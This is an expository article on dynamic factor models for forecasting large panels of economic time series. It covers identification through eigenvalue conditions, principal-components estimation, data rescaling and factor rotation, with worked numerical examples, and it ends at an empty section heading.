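# Dynamic factor models: recovering the common component of many time series for forecasting

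## What is a dynamic factor model?

A dynamic factor model is a statistical model for a large number of time series that move together. It splits each series into a common component and an idiosyncratic component. The common component reflects a few unobserved variables, called factors, which affect all of the series, some sooner than others. The idiosyncratic component is the remaining movement, which is specific to one series or shared only weakly with others. Economists apply these models mainly to macroeconomic and financial data, where a hundred or more monthly indicators of output, employment, prices and interest rates may follow the same business cycle. Barigozzi and Hallin (2023) report in *Dynamic Factor Models* that central banks, financial institutions and statistical institutes use them widely.

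A forecaster observes a panel, meaning n series over the same T periods, but not the common and idiosyncratic components that make up each series. The task is to estimate the common component from the panel.

### Too many coefficients

The obvious way to forecast many related series at once is a vector autoregression, or VAR, which predicts each series from the recent past of all of them. With one lag it reads

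xₜ = A xₜ₋₁ + uₜ,

where xₜ stacks the n series at date t, A is an n × n matrix of coefficients and uₜ holds the surprises. A contains n² coefficients, and each further lag adds another n². The variances and covariances of the surprises add n(n + 1)/2 more. For one lag the total is n(3n + 1)/2, which Barigozzi and Hallin put at 610 for 20 series and 15,050 for 100.

Forty years of monthly data give 480 observations of each series. With 100 series and four lags, each equation of the VAR would have 400 coefficients to estimate from fewer than 480 data points, so ordinary least squares would fit the past closely and forecast badly. Longer samples help little. Lippi, Deistler and Anderson (2022) point out in *High-Dimensional Dynamic Factor Models* that economies change their structure, so old data may describe an economy that no longer exists.

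There are other remedies. Peña, Smucler and Yohai (2017), in *Forecasting Multiple Time Series with One-Sided Dynamic Principal Components*, mention Bayesian VARs, which pull the coefficients towards values chosen in advance, and autoregressions whose coefficient matrices have reduced rank. But they describe factor models as the most popular choice for large data sets, and the arithmetic makes it easy to see why. Suppose that one factor and its first lag account for all the correlation among 100 series. The model then needs 200 coefficients to link the series to the factor, 100 idiosyncratic variances and a handful of numbers for the factor itself. (This flatters the factor model slightly, since idiosyncratic components often have some persistence of their own. One autoregressive coefficient for each brings the count to about 400, still a long way from 15,050.)

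According to Peña and colleagues, the economists James Stock and Mark Watson forecast a series by adding forecasts of its two components. They forecast the common component using the whole panel and the idiosyncratic component from its own past.

### One factor and its lags

The simplest dynamic factor model has one factor fₜ, which each series may feel at once or with a delay of up to k periods:

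xᵢₜ = b₀ᵢ fₜ + b₁ᵢ fₜ₋₁ + … + bₖᵢ fₜ₋ₖ + eᵢₜ.

Here i labels the series and t the period. The coefficients b are the loadings. b₀ᵢ is the response of series i to the factor's current value, b₁ᵢ is its response to last period's value, and so on. Everything on the right except eᵢₜ is the common component, χᵢₜ. The remaining term, eᵢₜ, is the idiosyncratic component. The factor is uncorrelated with the idiosyncratic components. For simplicity, every variable has mean zero.

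Take k = 1 and four series with invented loadings.

| Series | Loading on fₜ | Loading on fₜ₋₁ | Common component if fₜ = 2 and fₜ₋₁ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 1.2 |

Series 1 responds immediately, as new orders might, and series 3 responds one period late, as employment might. Next period the common component of series 3 will be 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, however the factor changes by then. A forecaster who can work out fₜ from the early series therefore already knows the late series' common component for next period, which is much of the reason to allow for lags.

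The lags can also disappear from the notation. Define two new factors, F₁ₜ = fₜ and F₂ₜ = fₜ₋₁. Series 2 becomes

x₂ₜ = 0.5 F₁ₜ + 0.5 F₂ₜ + e₂ₜ,

and the other three follow the same pattern, with the table's two columns of loadings as the coefficients. Every factor now enters every equation in the same period. A factor in this form is a static factor, while the original fₜ, which different series may pick up at different lags, is a dynamic factor. One dynamic factor with k lags turns into k + 1 static factors, as Smucler (2017), in *Consistency of Generalized Dynamic Principal Components in Dynamic Factor Models*, sets out. With q dynamic factors the number is r = q(k + 1), in the account of Doz and Fuleky (2019), in *Dynamic Factor Models*.

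The rewriting is exact, and it lets statisticians use methods built for models without lags. However, F₂ₜ is F₁ₜ lagged by one period, and methods that treat the two as unrelated variables don't use this relationship.

Strictly, q(k + 1) is the maximum number of static factors. Lippi and colleagues define the number of static factors, r, as the smallest number of variables whose weighted sums give all the common components at a given date. If every series in the panel had a lagged loading half its current loading, the single variable gₜ = fₜ + 0.5 fₜ₋₁ could replace both F₁ₜ and F₂ₜ, and r would be 1. The loadings in the table are not proportional in this way, so that panel needs two static factors.

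### Covariances, eigenvalues and weak correlation

Most of the theory assumes that the series are stationary, which here means that their means do not change over time and that the covariance between any two observations depends on how many periods separate them, not on the date. The level of GDP is not stationary because it trends upwards, but its growth rate comes much closer. Researchers therefore usually transform their data before fitting a model.

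An autocovariance is the covariance between a series and its own value some number of periods earlier. For a panel of n series, the autocovariance matrix at lag l is the n × n table whose entry in row i and column j is the covariance between the current value of series i and the value of series j from l periods earlier. At lag zero this is the ordinary covariance matrix, with the variances of the series on its diagonal.

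The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are the variances of particular weighted sums of the n series, with weights whose squares add up to one. The largest eigenvalue is the largest variance that any such sum can have. The second is the largest variance among sums whose weights are orthogonal to the weights that give the first, and so on down to the n-th.

An example shows why factor theory relies so heavily on eigenvalues. Let every series be xᵢₜ = fₜ + eᵢₜ, where the factor and all the idiosyncratic components have variance 1 and are uncorrelated with one another. If each series has weight 1/√n, the factor parts reinforce each other and contribute n to the variance of the weighted sum, while the idiosyncratic parts largely cancel and contribute 1. The largest eigenvalue is this total variance, n + 1. Any orthogonal set of weights sums to zero, which eliminates the factor and leaves a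 variance of 1. A panel of 100 such series therefore has one eigenvalue of 101 and ninety-nine eigenvalues of 1. Doubling the panel to 200 series raises the first eigenvalue to 201 and leaves the others at 1. A factor is called pervasive when its eigenvalue grows in proportion to n, as it does here.

The example is an exact factor model, in which idiosyncratic components of different series have zero correlation, so the factors explain every covariance between series. Real panels rarely meet this condition. Car and steel production, for example, share some movements unrelated to the general business cycle. An approximate factor model permits such correlation as long as the largest eigenvalue of the idiosyncratic covariance matrix stays below a fixed bound as n grows. Suppose each idiosyncratic component has variance 1. If the components are correlated only in pairs, with a correlation of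 0.5 within each pair, the largest eigenvalue is 1.5 for any number of pairs. If all n components have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, it is 1 + 0.5(n − 1), which grows without limit, and what looked like idiosyncratic noise contains another factor. Under this looser definition, a fixed number of series does not determine which movements are common, and the split between common and idiosyncratic components becomes unique only as n goes to infinity.

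Some of the theory uses the spectral density, which splits the variance of a stationary series by frequency, from slow cycles to rapid fluctuations. For a panel of n series, it is an n × n matrix at each frequency, with its own eigenvalues. The number of dynamic factors is the rank of the common component's spectral density, and the number of static factors is the rank of its covariance matrix. The four series in the table have one dynamic factor and two static factors.

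### Fit error and recovery error

Suppose a method uses a few estimated factors to produce a reconstruction x̂ᵢₜ of the panel. The fit error is the average of (xᵢₜ − x̂ᵢₜ)² over all series and periods, which measures how far the reconstruction is from the data. The recovery error is the average of (χᵢₜ − x̂ᵢₜ)², which measures how far it is from the true common component. The fit error can always be computed, but computing the recovery error requires knowing χ. Researchers know χ only in simulations, where they generate it themselves, so otherwise they have to use theory to work out how large the recovery error is likely to be.

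The two are easy to confuse, and a small fit error can be a bad sign. Since xᵢₜ = χᵢₜ + eᵢₜ, expanding the square gives

fit error = average of eᵢₜ² + recovery error − 2 × average of eᵢₜ(x̂ᵢₜ − χᵢₜ).

If the reconstruction equals the common component exactly, the last two terms are zero and the fit error equals the average squared idiosyncratic component. A good method should come close to this result. A fit error of zero means that the reconstruction reproduces all the data, including the noise, so the recovery error equals the average squared idiosyncratic component. Any method can reach zero fit error by using as many factors as there are series.

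In many panels, a model that recovers the common component correctly still has a large fit error. Barigozzi and Hallin stress that factors account for the covariances between series but not necessarily for their variances, because idiosyncratic variances can be high. If idiosyncratic movements make up 70% of the variance in a panel, even a perfect estimate of the common component leaves that 70% unexplained.

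Smucler uses the identity above to explain why so many estimators minimise the fit error. If the method allows enough lags, the true factor with its true loadings is among the candidates it searches, and its fit error is the average of eᵢₜ². The minimum fit error cannot be higher than that, so the recovery error is at most 2 × the average of eᵢₜ(x̂ᵢₜ − χᵢₜ), which measures how much noise has entered the reconstruction. A reconstruction from a few factors can follow little of the noise when it is nearly unrelated across hundreds of series, so this term is small over a long enough sample. It can be larger with many factors or few series.

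### How the assumptions changed

Factor models come from psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman proposed that an unobserved general ability lay behind people's performance on different cognitive tests. In the modern version of his model, the observations are independent draws, the loadings are static, the idiosyncratic components are uncorrelated with each other, and the number of variables, n, is fixed. With n fixed, more observations improve the estimates of the loadings but can't eliminate the error in the estimated factors. If there is a single factor and every loading equals 1, the natural estimate of the factor for one observation is the average of the n variables, which is fₜ plus the average of n idiosyncratic terms. If those terms have variance 1, the error has variance 1/4 with four variables and 1/100 with a hundred, however large T is. Barigozzi and Hallin call this benefit of adding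 variables the "blessing of dimensionality". It is why a large n helps a factor model, although it makes a VAR unworkable.

The first change, made by Geweke (1977) in *The dynamic factor analysis of economic timeseries models* and Sims and Sargent (1977) in *Business Cycle Modeling*, was to drop the assumption that observations are independent over time and give the factors lagged effects, since economic series do not all react to the same event in the same month. According to Doz and Fuleky, early applications suggested that a few factors could account for much of the behaviour of the main economic aggregates. These models still covered a fixed number of series and were exact, meaning that they assumed zero correlation between the idiosyncratic components. That assumption is plausible for a handful of well-chosen series but very implausible for two hundred.

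Gary Chamberlain and Michael Rothschild removed that assumption in 1983, in work on financial markets. They started from the idea of diversification. In a portfolio spread over enough assets, the risks specific to each firm average out, even if some firms' risks are mildly related, and the market-wide risks remain. They formalized this as the approximate factor model's condition that the idiosyncratic eigenvalues stay bounded as n goes to infinity. But they returned to static loadings, and Barigozzi and Hallin note in *The Dynamic, the Static, and the Weak Factor Models* (2024) that Chamberlain and Rothschild did not consider how to estimate the model from data.

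Around 2000, several groups independently took up both ideas. Stock and Watson kept static loadings and an approximate model, and supplied the missing estimation theory for forecasting with time series. In *Forecasting Using Principal Components From a Large Number of Predictors*, they proved that forecasts from estimated factors approach those made from the true factors as n and T both grow. In the companion article, *Macroeconomic Forecasting Using Diffusion Indexes*, they used the method to forecast eight monthly US series up to 24 months ahead from 215 predictors.

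In *The generalized dynamic-factor model* (2000), Mario Forni, Marc Hallin, Marco Lippi and Lucrezia Reichlin combined the lagged loadings of 1977 with the weakly correlated idiosyncratic components of 1983, and let the number of lags be infinite. They used the model to build an index of current economic activity for the European Union. Their generalised dynamic factor model (GDFM) contains the earlier versions as special cases. Barigozzi and Hallin (2024) emphasise that any stationary panel can be split into the GDFM's common and idiosyncratic components, although one of them may be zero, whereas Chamberlain and Rothschild assumed their decomposition as part of the model. Barigozzi and Hallin argue for the GDFM, which Hallin helped invent, over the static approximate model, but they concede that the static model remains far more popular in applied work.

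## When is the split into common and idiosyncratic parts unique?

Even a forecaster who knows every variance and covariance in a panel exactly may not be able to tell how much of each series is common. *Principal Component Analysis for High-Dimensional Approximate Factor Models in Time Series* (Barigozzi, 2026) separates two problems. Estimating the covariances requires many periods, but whether they determine the split depends only on n, the number of series. It is simplest to start by assuming the covariances are known and letting n vary.

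### Two series, many splits

Two series that each have variance 2, and whose covariance is 1, can be split into common and idiosyncratic parts in more than one way. A single factor with variance 1 contributes the product of the two loadings to the covariance. Loadings of 1 and 1 therefore account for all of it and leave uncorrelated remainders, and so do loadings of 1.25 and 0.8, because 1.25 × 0.8 is also 1.

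| | Loadings 1 and 1 | Loadings 1.25 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Common variance of series 1 | 1 | 1.5625 |
| Idiosyncratic variance of series 1 | 1 | 0.4375 |
| Common variance of series 2 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Idiosyncratic variance of series 2 | 1 | 1.36 |
| Covariance between the remainders | 0 | 0 |
| Best linear estimate of series 1's common component when x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 0 | 1 | 2.125 |

Both columns imply the same variances and covariance for the observed series, so no amount of data on these two series could distinguish between them. But the common share of series 1's variance is half in one column and over three-quarters in the other, and the last row shows that they give very different estimates from the same observations. Any pair of loadings b and 1/b fits equally well, as long as b lies between about 0.71 and 1.41. At the upper end, series 1 has no idiosyncratic component.

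If the model is exact, a third series removes the ambiguity because there are then three covariances, b₁b₂, b₁b₃ and b₂b₃, for three unknown loadings. For example, if all three covariances equal 1, the loadings must be all 1 or all −1, and choosing between these only changes the sign of the factor. Lippi and colleagues mention that such uniqueness results exist for a fixed number of series when there are few enough factors, though they consider exact models rather restrictive.

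In an approximate model the noise may be correlated, and then no finite number of series makes the split unique. If a panel has n series, each with variance 2 and each pair with covariance 1, loadings of 1 explain all of the covariance, as before. But loadings of 0.9 explain a covariance of 0.81, and one could attribute the other 0.19 to correlated noise. The resulting noise covariance matrix is valid for any n, but its largest eigenvalue is 1 + 0.19n, which is 2.9 for ten series, 20 for a hundred and 191 for a thousand. An approximate model requires a single bound on this eigenvalue that holds for every n, so the second split is ruled out only in the limit as n grows.

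Some other splits fail with fewer series. If the loading of series 1 is raised to 1.25 while all the others stay at 1, the noise in series 1 must have a covariance of −0.25 with the noise in every other series. This is just possible with eight series, but with nine, a weighted sum of the noise terms would need a negative variance. Adding series therefore narrows the range of possible loadings even for a series already in the panel.

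### The eigenvalue condition

The condition for a unique split is that, for some finite r that does not depend on n, the r largest eigenvalues of the observed series' covariance matrix grow without limit as n goes to infinity, while the rest stay below a fixed bound.

Adding new series to the panel doesn't change the covariances already in the matrix, so the largest eigenvalue can't fall, and neither can the second largest or any other. As the panel grows, each eigenvalue either levels off or grows without limit. The order in which the series are added doesn't affect which of the two happens. It can change the speed, as Lippi and colleagues show for the corresponding eigenvalues of the spectral density.

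In the panel with unit loadings and uncorrelated noise of variance 1, only the top eigenvalue, n + 1, grows with n, so r = 1. Averaging the series at each date recovers fₜ as n grows, because every series contains the same fₜ and the average of the noise terms has variance 1/n, which goes to zero. Regressing each series on the factor then gives its common component.

Lippi and colleagues work out the same argument for unequal loadings. Write S for the sum of the squared loadings, which makes the top eigenvalue S + 1. Weight each series by its loading, add up, and divide by S + 1. The result is

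f̂ₜ = [S/(S + 1)] fₜ + noise with variance S/(S + 1)².

The estimate contains slightly too little of the factor, which adds 1/(S + 1)² to the mean squared error, and some noise, which adds S/(S + 1)². The total is 1/(S + 1), which is 1/3 for two series with unit loadings and 1/101 for a hundred. It tends to zero if and only if S grows without limit.

For the same reason, as Barigozzi stresses, even a forecaster who knows the covariance matrix of a finite panel can only approximate the common component. The remaining error depends on how strong the common component is relative to the noise, and a longer sample does not reduce it.

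### When the noise is correlated

Averaging still removes the noise when the noise terms are somewhat correlated. The variance of a weighted sum of noise terms is at most the largest eigenvalue of the noise covariance matrix times the sum of the squared weights. In an equal-weighted average, each weight is 1/n, so the squared weights sum to 1/n. If the noise terms have unit variance and a correlation of 0.5 within pairs, the largest eigenvalue stays at 1.5 as n grows, so the noise in the average has a variance of at most 1.5/n. This bound is 50% higher than the variance with uncorrelated noise, but it still goes to zero.

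Gersing, Barigozzi and colleagues (2026), in *The Canonical Decomposition of Factor Models*, turn this into a definition. They consider all weighted averages in which the sum of the squared weights goes to zero as n grows, so that no handful of series dominates. They call noise idiosyncratic if it vanishes under every such average, which is equivalent to its eigenvalues being bounded. If the eigenvalues are bounded, the noise vanishes by the inequality just given. For the converse, suppose the largest noise eigenvalue, μ, grows without limit. Take its unit-length eigenvector as the weights and divide them by √μ. The squared weights then sum to 1/μ, which goes to zero, but the weighted sum has variance 1 for every n, so this average doesn't remove the noise.

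Eigenvalues are hard to reason about directly, and Barigozzi uses a simpler sufficient condition. Each series gets a total, which is the sum of the absolute covariances of its noise with the noise in every series, itself included. If a single bound holds for all the totals, however many series there are, it also holds for the largest eigenvalue. When noise is correlated in pairs, with variance 1 and covariance 0.5, each total is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

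Now let the correlation extend over a block. Suppose that a fifth of the series belong to one industry, and that the noise terms within it all have a correlation of 0.5 with one another. The block contains 0.2n series, so its largest noise eigenvalue is

1 + 0.5(0.2n − 1) = 0.5 + 0.1n,

which grows with the panel. The noise in the block behaves exactly like a second factor, with a loading of about 0.71 on each series in the industry and zero on the rest. Combined with the general factor, it gives a panel of 100 series two large eigenvalues, 103.1 and 8.4, and a panel of 1,000 series 1,022.6 and 78.9. All the others are at most 1. The condition now holds with r = 2, and what the forecaster called industry noise belongs to the common component.

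This depends on how the panel grows, though. If the industry has only 20 series and every new series comes from elsewhere, its noise eigenvalue stays at 10.5 and its movements remain idiosyncratic. The first 100 series are identical in the two cases. Barigozzi and Hallin discuss this in relation to Marc Hallin and Roman Liška's work on factors that are common within some blocks of a panel and idiosyncratic in others. They point out that the data contain no information about how a block's share would change in a larger panel. The analyst has to choose a scenario, and the only reason to choose one is that it approximates the finite panel well. They argue that assuming the share stays at its observed value is likely to approximate the panel better than assuming it shrinks to zero.

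That advice seems right, but it also means that the split is unique only once someone has specified the infinite panel whose first n series are the data.

### From the eigenvalue gap to the factor model

The central result of the theory reverses the argument so far by starting from the eigenvalues and deriving the factor model. It comes from *Arbitrage, Factor Structure, and Mean-Variance Analysis on Large Asset Markets* (Chamberlain and Rothschild, 1982), which extends a result by the economist Stephen Ross. Ross had shown that if asset returns have a factor structure, their means are approximately linear in the loadings. Chamberlain and Rothschild proved that an approximate factor structure is sufficient for this. They also showed that if only K eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of returns are unbounded, an approximate factor structure exists and is unique, with the corresponding K eigenvectors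 serving as the loadings.

Barigozzi and Hallin state the result as an equivalence. For a stationary panel, the following are the same:

- the r-th eigenvalue of the observed covariance matrix diverges and the (r + 1)-th stays bounded;
- the panel has an approximate factor model with r static factors, in which all r nonzero eigenvalues of the common component diverge and all the idiosyncratic eigenvalues stay bounded.

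The common and idiosyncratic components are uncorrelated in the same period, so the covariance matrix of the observed series is the sum of their covariance matrices. By Weyl's inequality, a standard bound on the eigenvalues of a sum of matrices, the r-th observed eigenvalue is at least as large as the r-th common eigenvalue, which diverges. The (r + 1)-th observed eigenvalue is at most the largest idiosyncratic eigenvalue, because the common component has only r factors and its (r + 1)-th eigenvalue is therefore zero.

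The converse takes more work, since nobody has assumed that factors exist and the proof has to construct them. Leaving aside some care about limits, the argument of Barigozzi and Hallin goes like this:

1. Consider weighted sums of the series at one date, with squared weights that add up to one, and pick out those whose variance grows without limit.
2. Split each of these sums into a part made from the first r principal components (the weighted sums that produce the r largest eigenvalues) and a part made from all the others. The variance of the second part cannot exceed the (r + 1)-th eigenvalue, which is bounded.
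3. Rescale the whole sum to have variance 1. The second part shrinks to nothing. In the limit, therefore, every exploding sum is a combination of the same r variables.
4. Project each series on those r variables. The projection is its common component and the coefficients are its loadings.
5. Check the remainders. If their largest eigenvalue diverged, some weighted sum of them would explode and would have to be a combination of the same r variables. But the remainders are uncorrelated with those variables by construction, so this can't happen.

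Uniqueness comes out of the same construction. As Gersing and colleagues put the theorem, r and both components are uniquely determined by the observed process, and the common component is the projection of each series on whatever survives averaging. Averages involve only observed series, so there is no freedom left in choosing them. (There is freedom in choosing the r factors, since any equivalent set of r combinations will do, but their choice does not affect the common component.)

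Barigozzi and Hallin's version differs from the original only in requiring the eigenvalues of the common component to diverge. They note that Chamberlain and Rothschild's definition of an approximate factor structure lacked this requirement, so a variable that moves only one series could count as an extra factor. The number of factors could then be r or anything larger, and the existence of the model did not imply the eigenvalue gap. They call this a very minor logical issue, which the added requirement fixes.

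More importantly, the eigenvalue condition involves only the observed series, so a statistician does not have to assume unobservable components with convenient properties. Barigozzi and Hallin also show that a stationary panel always splits into a part that survives averaging across series at each date and a part that does not. The eigenvalue gap is needed only to ensure that a finite number of factors drives the first part. Still, the condition is observable only in principle, because any finite panel has n finite eigenvalues, and further series could always make the r-th level off or the (r + 1)-th diverge.

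### Why estimation needs a growth rate

The eigenvalue condition requires divergence, but not at any particular speed. The averaging error is 1/(S + 1), so it still goes to zero if S grows like √n instead of n, although the forecaster then needs 10,000 series for the accuracy that 100 series with unit loadings would give. Slow convergence is enough for identification, which concerns the limit and assumes the covariances are known.

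When the covariances are estimated, a factor whose eigenvalue grows slowly with n may be hard to distinguish from sampling error. Each sample covariance has an error of roughly 1/√T. In the worst case, these errors reinforce one another across the n × n matrix and produce a spurious eigenvalue of roughly n/√T. If the factor's eigenvalue is proportional to n, the ratio of the spurious eigenvalue to the factor's is roughly 1/√T, which becomes negligible as the sample gets longer, whatever n does. If the factor's eigenvalue grows like √n, the ratio is roughly √(n/T), which goes to zero only if T grows faster than n.

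Linear growth avoids this problem, and the proofs use it directly. Barigozzi divides the sample covariance matrix by n and shows that the result converges to the covariance matrix of the common component, also divided by n. After this division, the bounded noise eigenvalues go to zero, while the r common eigenvalues converge to positive limits. If the common eigenvalues grew more slowly than n, they would go to zero too. According to Barigozzi and Hallin, the main papers on estimating static factors by principal components, from Stock and Watson onwards, all assume linear growth, although it does not affect whether the number of factors is identified. Forni and colleagues assumed no growth rate when they introduced the generalised dynamic factor model in 2000, so they could not establish how fast their estimates converge.

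### Lags that averaging at one date cannot find

The theorem guarantees that the split is unique, but it may not be the split a forecaster wants. The common part is whatever does not average out across series in the same period. Lippi and colleagues give two examples in which this definition leaves out part of a dynamic factor's effect.

In the first, the factor fₜ is white noise, meaning that its values in different periods are uncorrelated. Every series responds to its current value, and series 1 also responds to its lag:

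x₁ₜ = fₜ + fₜ₋₁ + e₁ₜ,

xᵢₜ = fₜ + eᵢₜ for i > 1.

The model has two static factors, fₜ and fₜ₋₁, but only series 1 loads on the second, however large the panel becomes. If all the variances are 1, the first eigenvalue of the covariance matrix grows with n and the second never exceeds 2. Principal components therefore recover only fₜ. The estimated common component of series 1 is fₜ and its estimated idiosyncratic component is fₜ₋₁ + e₁ₜ, so two-thirds of its variance appears idiosyncratic when the true share is one-third.

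Their second example gives every series a response to the lag, with common components

χᵢₜ = fₜ + Mᵢ fₜ₋₁,

where the squares of the coefficients Mᵢ have a finite sum. Coefficients of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy this, since their squares add up to about 1.64. Again principal components recover only fₜ, and Mᵢ fₜ₋₁ goes into the idiosyncratic component of every series. It is therefore not enough for infinitely many series to load on a lag. The loadings must also not decline too fast. With 1/√i in place of 1/i, the sum of squares diverges, if only as slowly as the logarithm of n, and the lag qualifies as a second static factor.

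Neither example contradicts the uniqueness theorem. The static model requires the two components to be uncorrelated only within the same period, and fₜ₋₁ is uncorrelated with fₜ but perfectly correlated with last period's common component. Gersing and colleagues observe that many papers exclude such cases by assuming that the components are uncorrelated at all leads and lags.

This loss can make forecasts worse. In the first example, a forecaster with a large panel can work out today's factor, fₜ, which is part of tomorrow's value of series 1. Using it gives a one-step forecast with an error variance of 2. If the forecaster instead splits series 1 by principal components and predicts each part from its own past, the error variance is 3, because neither part is predictable that way. Regressing series 1 directly on last period's estimated factor would bring the error variance back to 2, so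 the larger error comes from forecasting the two parts separately.

White noise is the worst case. Gersing and colleagues consider a similar model in which the factor is persistent, with a correlation of a between one period and the next, and a fixed number of series respond to its lag. Today's factor can then be used to estimate much of yesterday's, so the static split misses only fₜ₋₁ − a fₜ, whose variance is 1 − a² times that of the factor. With a = 0.9 that is 19% of the lag's variance, compared with all of it when a = 0. They also construct an extreme example in which each series repeats the previous one a period later, so series 2 tomorrow equals series 1 today. One white-noise factor drives every series, and the next value of every series but the first is perfectly predictable. But the series are all uncorrelated at any given date, so the static model finds no factors.

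Averages that also include past and future values recover the missing lags, as Lippi and colleagues confirm in both of their examples. The corresponding condition uses the eigenvalues of the spectral density instead of those of the covariance matrix. The difference matters more for some real series than for others. In a panel of US monthly indicators, Gersing and colleagues estimate that the part of the common component that the static split misses accounts for roughly 10% of the variance of the unemployment rate and of consumer price inflation, but less than 2% for industrial production.

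## What do the standardisation conditions fix?

In work on factor models, "standardisation" can mean two unrelated things. Analysts standardise the data by rescaling every series to mean zero and variance one. They also standardise, or normalise, the factors and loadings, because the data do not determine the factors' scale and orientation. Rescaling the data changes the estimated common component, but normalising the factors does not. Some consistency proofs also assume that BB′/n → I, which looks like a normalisation but also restricts how the series respond to the factor.

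### Rescaling the data

The principal components estimator chooses r factors and their loadings to minimise the fit error. An error of 2 counts the same in every series, whatever the units, so a series with a large variance can dominate the result.

Suppose five series follow xᵢₜ = fₜ + eᵢₜ, where the factor and all the noise terms have variance 1 and are uncorrelated. If someone records series 1 in a unit ten times smaller, its values become ten times as large and its variance rises from 2 to 200. With the covariances known exactly, the leading principal component is as follows.

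| | Units as recorded | Every series rescaled to variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on series 1 | 0.995 | 0.447 |
| Weight on each other series | 0.050 | 0.447 |
| Squared correlation with fₜ | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| Share of series 1's variance explained (true common share 50%) | over 99.9% | 60% |
| Share of each other series' variance explained (true common share 50%) | 26% | 60% |

Series 1 alone has a squared correlation of 0.50 with the factor, so in the recorded units the other four series contribute almost nothing. The estimated common component includes nearly all the noise in series 1. Adding more series improves the estimate slowly. With 100 series, one of them still in the wrong unit, the squared correlation is 0.72, compared with 0.99 after rescaling.

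Dividing a series by its standard deviation sᵢ has the same effect as dividing its squared errors by sᵢ². The estimator then minimises the average fraction of variance left unexplained, which gives each series equal weight. Multiplying each estimated common component by sᵢ and adding the mean restores the original units. Rescaling does not alter the theoretical split between common and idiosyncratic components. As long as the standard deviations stay between two fixed positive bounds, eigenvalues that grow without limit continue to do so after rescaling, and bounded ones stay bounded.

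Barigozzi recommends always standardising each series over time, even when the computation uses the T × T matrix of products between periods. Standardised series have equal total variances, but their noise variances can still differ. If two series both have noise of variance 1, and common components of variance 1 and 9, standardising leaves them with noise variances of 0.5 and 0.1. Least squares does not account for this difference. Bai and Li show in *Statistical Analysis of Factor Models of High Dimension* that maximum likelihood can, because it estimates the noise variances together with the loadings.

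Some methods leave the rescaling to the user. Peña and colleagues define their one-sided dynamic principal component (ODPC) as the weighted sum of present and past data that minimises the fit error in the data's own units. In their simulations, they standardised the data for two rival methods and converted the forecasts back. Anyone applying ODPC to series in mixed units would need to standardise them and convert the forecasts back too, or risk the problem in the table.

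Subtracting the sample means also introduces an error in the estimated factor that adding series cannot average away. The factor's average over the sample is rarely zero, and centring removes it from every series. In the unit-loading example, Barigozzi's results imply that the estimated factor has an error variance of roughly 1/n + Ω/T, where Ω is the factor's variance plus all its autocovariances, at leads and lags. If the factor has variance 1 and keeps 90% of its value from one month to the next, Ω is 19. With 100 series and 480 months, the centring term is then 0.040, four times the 1/n term. Forecasts of the series themselves are unaffected, because the analyst adds back the sample means, which contain the factor's average.

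### Many factors, one common component

The four-series example in the first section had static factors F₁ₜ = fₜ and F₂ₜ = fₜ₋₁. Their sum, G₁ₜ = F₁ₜ + F₂ₜ, and their difference, G₂ₜ = F₁ₜ − F₂ₜ, would describe the example equally well. If fₜ = 2 and fₜ₋₁ = 1, then G₁ₜ = 3 and G₂ₜ = 1.

| Series | Loadings on F₁ and F₂ | Loadings on G₁ and G₂ | Common component, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 2.0 |
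| 2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0, 0.9 | 0.45, −0.45 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.8, −0.4 | 0.2, 0.6 | 1.2 |

In general, let Λ be the n × r matrix of loadings and Fₜ the vector of r static factors. For any invertible r × r matrix K,

ΛFₜ = (ΛK)(K⁻¹Fₜ),

so loadings ΛK and factors K⁻¹Fₜ give exactly the same common component. The literature calls this a rotation, although K may stretch the factors as well as turn them.

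K has r² entries, so it takes r² restrictions to settle on one version. Two sets are common, and both require the diagonal entries they leave free to be distinct and in descending order:

- The factors are uncorrelated with variance 1, and Λ′Λ/n is diagonal.
- Λ′Λ/n is the identity matrix, and the factors are uncorrelated but may have any variances.

In each set of conditions, requiring one matrix to be the identity imposes r(r + 1)/2 restrictions and requiring the other to be diagonal imposes r(r − 1)/2, for a total of r². With two factors, the identity condition imposes three restrictions, which fix both scales and make the factors uncorrelated (or the loadings orthogonal). The diagonal condition imposes one, which fixes the angle through which the two factors could still be rotated. If two of the ordered diagonal entries are equal, this angle is not fixed. The sign of each factor remains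 arbitrary, and analysts fix it by a further convention, such as making the first nonzero loading positive.

Bai and Ng (2020) use the first set in *Simpler Proofs for Approximate Factor Models of Large Dimensions*, while Stock and Watson use the second. In practice the estimates differ only in how they divide the scale between factors and loadings. Bai and Ng have to state their error bounds for the factors and loadings relative to a rotation matrix, but this matrix cancels out of the bound for the common component.

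### What depends on the choice

A regression forecast doesn't depend on the rotation of the factors. If the best forecast from the factors is β′Fₜ, then a regression on K⁻¹Fₜ has coefficients K′β and gives the same forecast. Forecasts from an unrestricted VAR for all r factors don't depend on the rotation either.

The choice of rotation does affect the forecast if the forecaster fits a separate autoregression to each factor. Suppose that fₜ in the four-series example is white noise and that next month's common component for series 3 is again 1.8. A VAR for F₁ and F₂ forecasts this correctly, because next month's F₂ is this month's F₁. Separate autoregressions for F₁ and F₂ forecast zero, because neither factor is correlated with its own past. For G₁ and G₂, separate one-lag autoregressions have coefficients of 0.5 and −0.5 and forecast 1.5 and −0.5, which gives 0.9 for series 3. The common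 component is the same in all three cases, so the forecasts differ only because the separate autoregressions ignore the links between factors. The rotation also matters if the forecaster drops some of the factors or penalises large coefficients.

The interpretation of the factors depends completely on the choice of restrictions. Series 2 responds to both F₁ and F₂ but only to G₁, and the data cannot show which is right. An analyst who calls the first estimated factor "real activity" because output and employment load on it is naming one of infinitely many equivalent versions. The two usual sets of restrictions are mathematically convenient, but there is no economic reason to expect the forces that drive an economy to have orthogonal loadings. Despois and Doz (2022), in *Identifying and interpreting the factors in factor models via sparsity*, write that estimated factors are notoriously hard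 to interpret unless the analyst imposes a meaning through restrictions. They look instead at versions in which many loadings are zero.

An analyst can also tie the factors to named series. If the loadings of the first r series form an identity matrix, each of those series equals one factor plus noise. This again imposes r² restrictions, but the choice of the first r series is now an economic assumption that can be wrong.

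### Standard errors for factors and loadings

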